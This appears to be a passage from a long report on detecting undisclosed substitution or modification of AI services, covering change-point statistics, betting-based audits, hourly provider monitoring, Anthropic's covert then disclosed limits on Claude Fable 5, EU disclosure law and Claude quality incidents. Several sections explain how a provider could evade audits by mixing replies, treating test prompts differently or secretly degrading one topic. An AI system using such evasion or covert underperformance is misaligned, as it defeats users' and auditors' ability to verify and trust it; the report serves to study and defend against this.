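The client can use CUSUM without guessing when the change happened. As *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains, CUSUM in effect tests every possible date and keeps the one with the strongest evidence. After an alarm, the client can estimate the date of the change as the last time the total was zero, which helps in looking for the cause.

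### Trading false alarms against delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Suppose the client starts a total at a given message and lets it run without a floor. If the adviser is still writing the messages, the probability that the total ever reaches the threshold $b$ is at most $e^{-b}$, by the same argument as for the upper line in Wald's test.

CUSUM in effect starts a new total at every message and raises the alarm when any total reaches $b$. At most one start in $e^b$ leads to a false alarm, so the average wait for a false alarm, called the "average run length", is at least $e^b$ messages.

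The delay is easier to work out. If the total is at zero when the substitute takes over, it has to climb to $b$ at an average of $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ per message, which is the KL divergence. To keep false alarms at least $\gamma$ messages apart on average, the client sets $b = \ln\gamma$, and the delay is

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{b}{D(Q\,\|\,P)} = \frac{\ln\gamma}{D(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

For one false alarm per 10,000 messages, the threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.21 and the delay is 9.21 / 0.0498, or about 185 messages.

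| Average messages between false alarms | Threshold | Delay in messages | Delay at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 92 | Five months |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 139 | Seven months |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 185 | Nine months |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | 231 | A year |

Making false alarms ten times as rare delays detection by only 46 more messages, which helps anyone who monitors many services. If each of 189 hourly monitors gave a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the auditor would get one about every 53 hours. To get one a year from all the monitors together, rather than one a year from each, the auditor would have to make each monitor's false alarms 189 times as rare, which would lengthen the detection delay by only 58%.

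No other method can do much better than CUSUM in the worst case. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden judged each method by its longest average delay, over every possible change date and every possible run of messages before it. He proved that when false alarms have to be very rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about $\ln\gamma / D(Q\,\|\,P)$, which CUSUM achieves. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) notes that Moustakides and Ritov later showed CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, even when false alarms are not rare.

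The figure of 185 is an approximation. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) warn in *E-detectors* that a threshold taken from the guarantee can be very conservative for CUSUM. For the question habit, a threshold of 9.21 would put false alarms more than 250,000 messages apart. A threshold of about 5.9 would be enough to space them 10,000 messages apart, with a delay of about 105 messages.

But that lower threshold assumes independent messages, and the client's record had 1.57 times as much variation between quarters as independent messages would. Multiplying the threshold by the same factor is a rough correction and gives 5.9 × 1.57 = 9.3, so the original threshold of 9.21 is about right for her. She can check it by running the procedure over the old messages and counting the alarms.

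### When the substitute's habits are unknown

CUSUM needs a prediction of how the substitute will behave. If the client watches for more questions but the substitute asks fewer, the total stays near zero. She can avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets.

Suppose she starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the adviser is still writing. Each bet must be fair, meaning that she neither gains nor loses on average if the claim is true. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that, if the claim is true, such bets have at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20 or more, however long she plays. A fortune of $20 is therefore good evidence against the claim. Statisticians call her fortune an e-value, a quantity that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis, here the claim, is true. She can check it after every message and stop whenever she likes, which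 would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

The likelihood ratio is already a fair bet. A message with a question multiplies the stake by 1.5 and any other message multiplies it by 0.786, and if the adviser is writing, the average is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.786 = 1. To cover both directions, the client can put 50 cents on a substitute that ends 45% of messages with a question and 50 cents on one that ends 15% that way. The second bet pays 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 for a question and 0.85 / 0.70 = 1.214 otherwise. If six of the next ten messages end with a question, her fortune is

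$$0.50 \times 1.5^6 \times 0.786^4 + 0.50 \times 0.5^6 \times 1.214^4 \approx 2.17 + 0.02 = \$2.19$$

If the substitute's rate is 45%, she needs roughly 74 messages to reach $20. About 14 of these are needed because she didn't know which way the rate would change, so half of her money went on the wrong bet. She can also adjust the bets as she goes, for example by using the share of questions in the new messages so far. The bets stay fair as long as she sets each one before she reads the message it is about.

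A single fortune has the same weakness as the total without a floor. Fixed bets lose steadily over years of genuine messages, so little may be left when the substitute arrives. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every message and adding up all the fortunes. If $L_n$ is the factor by which message $n$ multiplies every stake, the sum is

$$R_n = L_n\,(R_{n-1} + 1)$$

The client raises the alarm when $R_n$ reaches $10,000. False alarms then come at least 10,000 messages apart on average. While the adviser is still writing, the client stakes $1 per message in fair bets, so the average sum when she stops can't exceed the average number of messages. An alarm requires a sum of at least $10,000, so the average number of messages before a false alarm must be at least 10,000.

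With likelihood ratios as the bets, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an old alternative to CUSUM. At the same threshold, it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM, because it adds up the fortunes while CUSUM keeps only the largest. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that CUSUM is best in Lorden's worst case when the two methods' thresholds are tuned to give the same average run length. With the same tuning, Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay when the change comes long after monitoring began, which is closer to the client's situation.

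Betting also works when nobody has a good model of normal behaviour. Shin and colleagues applied it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and looked for a change from an average of −1 or worse to an average above +1. They set the method to keep false alarms at least 1,000 games (more than ten seasons) apart, and it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

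### An audit for shifts in behaviour

Richter and colleagues based an audit of language models on betting. In their example, a regulator has certified a model and wants to know whether the service still behaves like it. The auditor sends each prompt to both the certified model and the service, and a program scores each reply from 0 to 1 for one behaviour. For toxicity, the score can be read as the share of readers who would find the reply toxic.

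A small neural network places the bets. It learns from earlier replies to give higher values to scores typical of the certified model and lower values to scores typical of the service. If it gives $\phi(b)$ to the certified model's score and $\phi(b')$ to the service's, the auditor multiplies the fortune by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the network gives 0.1 and −0.1, the factor is 1.2. Seventeen such prompts in a row turn $1 into $22, which is enough to end a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the two models behave alike, the network can't distinguish their scores, so the auditor doesn't profit on average.

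The number $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Setting it above zero reduces every payout, so the bets make no profit on average from differences smaller than $\varepsilon$. An auditor can therefore ignore changes too small to matter, which isn't possible with a test for any difference at all.

The researchers tested the method with its tolerance set to zero by removing the safety training from three open models in stages. For Llama 3 8B, the audit detected even the stages closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. It detected larger changes with fewer prompts.

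They then set the tolerance to the amount that Llama 3's toxicity scores changed when they changed its temperature and other sampling settings. The audit still flagged all five versions that they had fine-tuned on supposedly unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, translation and writing code. One of these, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version trained to refuse fewer requests.

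The choice of tolerance can also hide a complete replacement. In a test of translation, the researchers set the tolerance to the amount of change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The audit almost always distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, after 100 prompts. When they repeated the test with larger versions of both models, the audit failed to distinguish them in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Adding examples had raised the larger Llama's translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as the larger Aya's 0.123. An auditor who cares only about translation quality might accept that result, but a customer who paid for Llama probably wouldn't.

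The audit also needs a program that can score the behaviour reliably, and for some behaviours, such as deception, nobody has a good one. It would not detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger, unless the prompts included the trigger. It also assumes that the service stays the same throughout the test, so for continuous monitoring an auditor would have to restart the test regularly or combine it with a method such as Shin's.

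### Gradual drift and moving baselines

So far we have assumed that the substitute takes over all at once, but behaviour can also change slowly. An operator may adjust a system prompt every few weeks, or a firm may have a model write a growing share of the adviser's messages. For example, the share of messages that end with a question might rise from 30% to 45%, at one percentage point a month.

The client's CUSUM total tends to rise only when the share is above 37%, the point at which the additions and subtractions cancel out, so it doesn't tend to rise during the first seven months. It reaches 9.21 about 20 months after the drift begins, compared with nine months after a sudden change. If the share stopped at 35%, an alarm would usually take more than a decade.

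She could tune the procedure to a smaller change, but then evidence accumulates more slowly. If she tunes it to a substitute at 37.5%, the formula gives a delay of about 720 messages, or three years. A sensible compromise is to run both versions and average them. Shin and colleagues show that the average of several such detectors keeps the same guarantee on false alarms.

Gradual drift is most dangerous when the baseline moves with it. Suppose the client compares each quarter's messages with those of the quarter before. The share rises by three points a quarter, but the difference between two samples of 60 messages has a standard deviation of more than eight points, so no single comparison is likely to reveal the drift. After 15 months, the adviser's old habit has disappeared from both samples. If she compares the new messages with the original three-year baseline instead, the difference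 reaches 15 points over the same period.

With a moving baseline, she also has only one chance to catch a sudden change. If she misses it in the first comparison, the substitute's messages become the baseline for the next one.

A fixed baseline avoids this, and Chauvin and colleagues use one in their border-input method. But it will eventually cause false alarms if a genuine adviser's habits change. The client should accept these false alarms and renew the baseline only after checking with the adviser in person. The client can also use a moving baseline as a quick check for sudden changes, but it shouldn't replace the fixed one.

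### Four months of hourly checks

Few people have monitored commercial language models continuously, partly because of the cost. One project, DailyBench, ran a set of standard test questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Because their one-token test, log probability tracking, is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could query 189 services, or endpoints, from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025.

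For each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the difference met two conditions:

- It was at least 12 standard deviations above its own running mean, taken over 100 hourly values.
- It was above 1.0, which means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

The first condition prevents false alarms on services whose log probabilities always vary a lot, and the second filters out small shifts. The researchers tracked many of the services for only part of the period, but their observations totaled 42.8 years. Hourly tests at the 5% level would have produced about 18,700 false alarms in that time. Their much stricter rule flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 services from seven of the ten providers.

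| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Services | Years of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

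Some of these differences are probably not due to chance alone. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes a year, OpenAI's services would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 0.3% if changes occur independently. Hyperbolic's zero is weak evidence, because a provider observed for so little time would show no changes about 21% of the time at the same rate. Changes may also come in groups, since a provider can update the software behind many services at once, which makes any ranking of providers less certain.

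All but three of the suspected changes were in models with published weights. Each provider chooses its own software, hardware and number format for these models, so the service can change even though the weights are fixed. Customers might expect these models to be the most stable, since anyone can download the same weights.

Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about the changes they had found by then. No provider confirmed a particular change. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

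The study therefore has no independent record of what changed and when, so nobody can say how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the rule missed. Most of the jumps are probably too large to be due to chance, but a real jump doesn't necessarily mean a new model. On one of Chutes's services, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

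The rule is likely to miss changes because it responds only to large, sudden ones. After a sudden change, the difference between the two 24-hour windows rises for about a day, then falls as the new behaviour fills both. Data from the first hours after the change also raise the running standard deviation, which makes the threshold of 12 standard deviations harder to reach. A shift that would score 3.0 if it happened at once would score only 0.05 if the provider spread it evenly over 60 days.

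The researchers suggest CUSUM as an alternative but did not try it. With a fixed baseline, it could add up shifts too small to trigger their rule, though it would also react to slow changes in server load. An operator is better placed to compare the two methods, because it can log its own changes and count how many each method detects.

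## Replacements that are partial or concealed

A firm could have a substitute model write only some of an adviser's messages, or only those on one subject, which would make the replacement much harder to detect from the replies. A company can also hide a change on purpose, as Anthropic briefly did with its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In such cases, better evidence may come from a label on each reply, a signed report from the hardware or a legal duty to disclose.

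### When the substitute writes one message in five

Suppose the firm picks a fifth of the adviser's messages at random and has the model write them. The adviser ends 30% of her messages with a question and the substitute 45%, so the client now sees questions in 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 45% = 33% of messages. For 5% false alarms and 80% power, she needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.458 + 0.842 \times 0.470}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}470$$

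messages. That takes six years, compared with three months for a complete replacement.

More generally, if the substitute writes a share $s$ of the messages, the client receives a mixture of the two output distributions, $M = (1-s)P + sQ$. For any set of outputs $A$,

$$M(A) - P(A) = s\,\bigl[Q(A) - P(A)\bigr]$$

The total variation distance between the mixture and the adviser is therefore $s$ times the distance between the substitute and the adviser. In the formula for $n$, the gap shrinks from 0.03 to $0.03s$, while the numerator hardly changes. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so the number of messages needed grows roughly as $1/s^2$.

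| Share the substitute writes | Messages ending with a question | Messages needed | Written by the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 62 | 62 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 240 | 120 |
| 20% | 33% | 1,470 | 294 |
| 10% | 31.5% | 5,824 | 582 |
| 5% | 30.75% | 23,200 | 1,160 |

A firm that uses the model sparingly can thus send more model-written messages before the client has a good chance of noticing.

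A running monitor has the same difficulty. At 33%, the client's CUSUM total keeps falling back to zero. If she retunes the monitor to detect 33%, each message adds only 0.0021 nats on average, so the total takes about 4,400 messages, or 18 years, to reach the threshold of 9.21.

Partial replacement does less to hide habits that the adviser never shows. If the substitute writes a fifth of the messages and uses emoji in 15% of its own, emoji appear in 3% of what the client receives. She has an 80% chance of seeing one within 53 messages, about five times as many as she would need if the substitute wrote every message.

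She can also do better by guessing how the firm divides the work. Suppose the model writes every message sent in the evening, and these make up a fifth of the total. If she compares new evening messages with old ones, the gap returns to the full 15 percentage points, so she needs 62 evening messages, which take about 15 months to arrive. But if she tries five such groupings, she should allow each one only a 1% false-alarm rate. She then needs 98 evening messages, which take two years to arrive.

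### When the substitute handles one subject

Suppose the model answers only questions about pensions, and the client's only regular test is a quarterly question about fees. The adviser still writes every answer about fees, so the distance between the old and new answers is zero, and repeating the test cannot reveal the replacement.

The cheapest tests for commercial models, log probability tracking and border inputs, use short artificial prompts. A provider that sends only programming questions to a cheaper model would pass them, because the advertised model would still answer the test prompts.

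An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing prompts at random from everything users ask. If a fraction $f$ of requests go to the substitute, the chance that at least one of $m$ random prompts reaches it is $1-(1-f)^m$. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 29 prompts when the substitute handles 10% of requests and 299 when it handles 1%. The auditor then has to repeat each prompt and analyse the subjects separately, since pooling all the replies would dilute the difference again.

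### An audit of tests against evasive providers

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Will Cai and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examined what happens when a provider tries to avoid detection. The provider might substitute a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another developer. It might also mix genuine and substitute replies at random, treat likely test questions differently or withhold information that auditors need.

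Most of the experiments concerned quantized copies, which cost less to run and behave much like the original.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Program trained to recognise a model's style | Told originals from quantized copies 49 to 52% of the time; guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model what it is | Revealed at most the family and developer; a false system prompt usually changed the answer |
| MMD test on text | Power of about 5% when an 8-bit copy wrote a fifth of the replies |
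| Standard exam questions | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one exam and its quantized copy 77.8% |
| Exact match at temperature 0 | No service's reply to any of 100 questions matched a local copy's |
| Log probabilities | Strongest signal, but readings varied with hardware and software |

The style programs failed only on subtle changes. In an earlier study, the same kind of program was right about 98% of the time when it compared different models, and about 80% when it compared larger and smaller models from the same family.

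The MMD result shows how mixing weakens a test. For two Llama models with 70 billion weights, the test's power on mixed replies was 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate the researchers had set. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when the quantized copy wrote every reply.

The researchers concluded that users have no general software method that works reliably against a determined provider. The conference abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* makes the stronger claim that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". That is fair for mild quantization and for providers that adapt to an audit, but too strong for cruder replacements, which Gao and colleagues' MMD test and Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test often detected. Averaging repeated requests, as Chauvin and colleagues did, also reduces the noise in log probabilities.

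### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic described a plan to make Fable less effective, without telling the user, at helping to build the most advanced language models. The plan covered tasks such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines.

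Willison (2026) quotes the original paragraph. Users would see when Fable's other new safeguards intervened, for example on a request about cybersecurity or biology. But the limits on AI development would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would "not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would weaken Fable's answers by modifying the prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, or using a small fine-tuned add-on. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

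People learned of the restriction by reading the card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quoted the paragraph on the day of the release. Ready, a developer who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy has taken effect. Frontier research is also hard to separate from ordinary software work, since many companies now train their own models.

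Goldman (2026) collected other objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the secret loss of access appalling and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the limits would hold back the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

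Only some of these objections concern secrecy. Showing the user a notice would resolve Ready's main worry but not Howard's. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that the policy plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how the model should behave. According to the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short.

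Anthropic gave different reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company says it feared speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

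Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which let the company release Fable quickly with few false positives. Anthropic now called hiding it the wrong choice.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told reporters. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice each time. The restriction remains, and Goldman reports that Anthropic warned harmless requests might now trigger the safeguard more often.

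Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic originally hid, which was whether the policy had affected a particular reply. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable defaulted to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described secret rerouting to a lesser model and claimed that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction. The original card contradicts both accounts, because Anthropic announced the policy there and ruled out switching to another model. The revised card confirms that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it was running. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* correctly describes an invisible loss of performance.

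Both the weakened Fable and Opus 4.8 count as substitutes, but Anthropic now tells the user when Opus takes over.

### Whether outputs could have revealed it

An auditor who didn't know about the policy would have had little chance of finding it. If 0.03% of requests trigger a restriction, the auditor needs about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If the auditor pools all the replies, the inverse-square rule implies that detection takes about 11 million times as many requests as it would if the replacement affected every request. A test prompt such as the letter "x" would presumably never have triggered the restriction.

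Organisations that build AI systems had a better chance of detecting the replacement, because the affected requests were concentrated among them. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, for example, the policy would have affected about 30% of their requests.

An auditor who knew which subject to check could have used tasks with known answers. Suppose the unrestricted model solves 80% of a set of tasks about training infrastructure and the weakened one solves 60%. Testing each version on 64 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

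But Anthropic announced the restriction at launch, so there was no earlier, unrestricted Fable to use as a baseline. The auditor could have compared Fable with Opus 4.8 instead. If Fable had done better than Opus on other programming tasks but worse on this subject, that would have been suspicious, though it could still have been an unintended result of training. The outputs might have justified asking Anthropic for an explanation, but they couldn't have shown that the weakness was a deliberate policy.

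Forethought warns that a company could target similar changes at a political party, a demographic group or a single person. If a change targets one person, pooling everyone's replies would hide it. A better test is to have several people send the same prompts from separate accounts and compare the replies by account. The accounts would have to resemble real ones, because a provider might use past conversations to decide whom to treat differently.

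### Labels on replies

The simplest alternative to inferring a replacement is for the operator to label each reply with the agent that produced it. Honest labels solve the mixture problem because the client can separate the substitute's messages from the adviser's without waiting six years.

Anthropic now discloses when Fable's safeguards intervene. Its web, desktop and mobile apps show the user which model answered. Its main API blocks the request by default and returns a category of reason. Developers can instead opt in to automatic fallback to another model, and the response data records the switch.

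Labels take almost no effort to add, but the user has to trust the operator to apply them correctly. A label with only the model's name would not have revealed the original Fable restriction, since the weakened model was still Fable. A more useful label could include a version code that changes whenever the operator alters the system prompt, the safeguards or any add-on to the model.

Forethought proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed changes of this kind and publish a "system spec", a description of how the whole deployed system should behave. An employee who found a breach would then have a clear reason to report it. Forethought considers such promises rather weak protection and expects outside verification to eventually replace them.

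### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields the programs and data inside it from interference, even by the machine's owner. A provider can run a model there and let customers check it in three steps:

1. The hardware computes a short code, called a hash, from the software and model weights that the provider loads. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash.
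2. The hardware signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one for the advertised model.

The connection also has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise a provider could show the customer an attestation from one machine but answer requests from another.

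*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured how much protection slowed a small Llama model (8 billion weights) running on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced the output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or 2.9%, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, the output fell by 15%. These results don't establish how much protection would slow a large model spread across many machines.

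With attestation, the customer relies on the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's word. Providers still have to adopt it, and someone has to publish trustworthy hashes and make the software open to inspection. A hash of only the main weights would not have revealed the first version of Fable's restriction, because modifying the prompt or the activations leaves those weights unchanged. For a closed model, outsiders could see that a hash had changed but not what the change did.

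A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it then sends a proof that those weights produced the reply from the given prompt, which the customer can check without seeing the weights. The Berkeley researchers focus on protected hardware instead because they consider the extra computation substantial for large language models. The customer still has to trust that the provider committed to the advertised model.

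Neither method works for a human adviser, who has no weights to check. The closest equivalent would be a digital signature made with a key that only she holds. It would show that she approved a message, but a model could still have written it.

### What disclosure law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure, chiefly in Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out its four duties:

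- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform those people.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI produced them. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

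These duties have further exceptions, including for law enforcement. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that most of the duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

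None of the four duties requires a provider to name the model or say when another replaces it. A user who already knows she is talking to AI therefore gets no further notice under Article 50 when the model changes. The same applies to the first version of Fable's restriction, since its users knew that Fable was an AI. A customer who pays for one model and receives another may have a claim under contract or consumer law, depending on what the provider promised.

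The adviser's client has more protection, at least if the model writes to her directly. The adviser's firm trained the model on the adviser's messages and runs it under the firm's own name, which would probably make the firm a provider. It would then have to tell the client, by the time of her first exchange with the model, that she is dealing with a model. The duty is less clear if the adviser reviews the model's drafts and sends them herself, because AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists direct communication between the system and the person among the conditions for it.

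| Replacement | Does Article 50 require telling the user about it? |
|---|---|
| One human adviser by another | No |
| A human adviser by a model that writes to the client | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| A human adviser by a model whose drafts she checks and sends | Uncertain |
| One model by another | No, if the user already knows it is AI |
| A model by the same model with altered settings | No, if the user already knows it is AI |

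The duty to mark generated text may cover the model's drafts, but the client needs software to detect a machine-readable mark. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to label what they produce.

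## Weighing users' complaints that an assistant has changed

When an operator doesn't announce a change, complaints are often the first sign of it. In 2025 and 2026, users of Claude noticed real faults that the developer's tests had missed, but the users were less reliable at identifying the cause. Since a large service also gets complaints when nothing has changed, a complaint is evidence of a change only to the extent that a change makes such a complaint more likely.

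Sorting complaints by symptom can reveal a fault that is too small to detect quickly in the total. Suppose a service with 100,000 users gets an average of 200 complaints a week about quality, with a standard deviation of 40 because of outages, holidays and the news. A fault then affects 1% of users, and 2% of those complain each week. The 20 extra complaints are only half a standard deviation, so the operator would need about 25 weeks of totals to detect the fault with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. But if the fault puts Thai words into English replies, and the operator normally gets one complaint a week about foreign words, 20 more will stand out immediately.

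### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse replies from Claude in early August. At first, the company couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It investigated only when the reports became more frequent later that month, and it found three faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect |
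|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code |
| A software fault in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out; confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if every misrouted reply had been wrong, average accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A test of 1,000 questions on a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it would probably have missed the drop. Anthropic also says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

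Some users had a much worse experience than average, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 400 of those requests (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If the errors are spread randomly, about a third of users get one or two bad replies. If each affected user stays on the wrong server throughout, eight users get only bad replies and the rest get none. The eight users' complaints would then be accurate, and so would other users' reports that Claude was working normally.

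On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the routing fault much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that denial, but the symptoms fit the explanation it gave. A company that wanted to save computing power would have little reason to insert Thai characters. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic told users in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had found the causes and put fixes in place.

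### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code followed a similar course the next spring. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users swapping anecdotes, test results and prompts to work out what had changed. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

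- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long Claude thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen.
- On 26 March, it tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by clearing Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had done things.
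- On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls.

The changes overlapped in a way that would have confused anyone looking for a single date.

| Dates | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort and the reasoning bug |
| 7–9 April | Reasoning bug |
| 10–15 April | None of the three, for users with the latest version |
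| 16–19 April | Length limits |

They also affected different people. A user who had set the effort to high by hand would have avoided the first change, and one who never left a session idle would have avoided the bug. Two colleagues could therefore have disagreed about whether anything was wrong, when it had started and whether it was over. Anthropic's staff initially did not reproduce the problems in their own use of the program or in their evaluations. According to InfoQ (2026), one reason was that they used different versions of the program from the public.

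Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the length limits. Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If this means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,300 separate tasks on each version to detect the drop with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. No single user could have noticed it reliably from the average alone, although the effect may have been larger on some tasks. The limits were in force for only four days, so they can't explain complaints made in March.

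Accounts differ on whether Anthropic told users about the changes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says the company silently degraded the product for seven weeks. But according to Anthropic's post, a message inside the program explained the lower default effort. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News in early April, added that the message let users opt out. One user replied that he hadn't known about the new default until the quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work. Cherny and the user can both be right, since people dismiss such messages without reading them. "Silently" is therefore wrong for the lower default but fair for the bug, which Anthropic didn't know about. The company's post doesn't mention telling users about the length limits.

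Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, but that the models themselves had not caused them. A user who said "they have swapped the model" would have been correct that the agent had changed but mistaken about why.

### One user's session records

The most detailed complaint included figures. PC Gamer, in *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, traced it to the GitHub account of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. But the records seem to belong to someone else, because benvanik (2026) published a report with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which describes the data as his own and calls the user "Ben".

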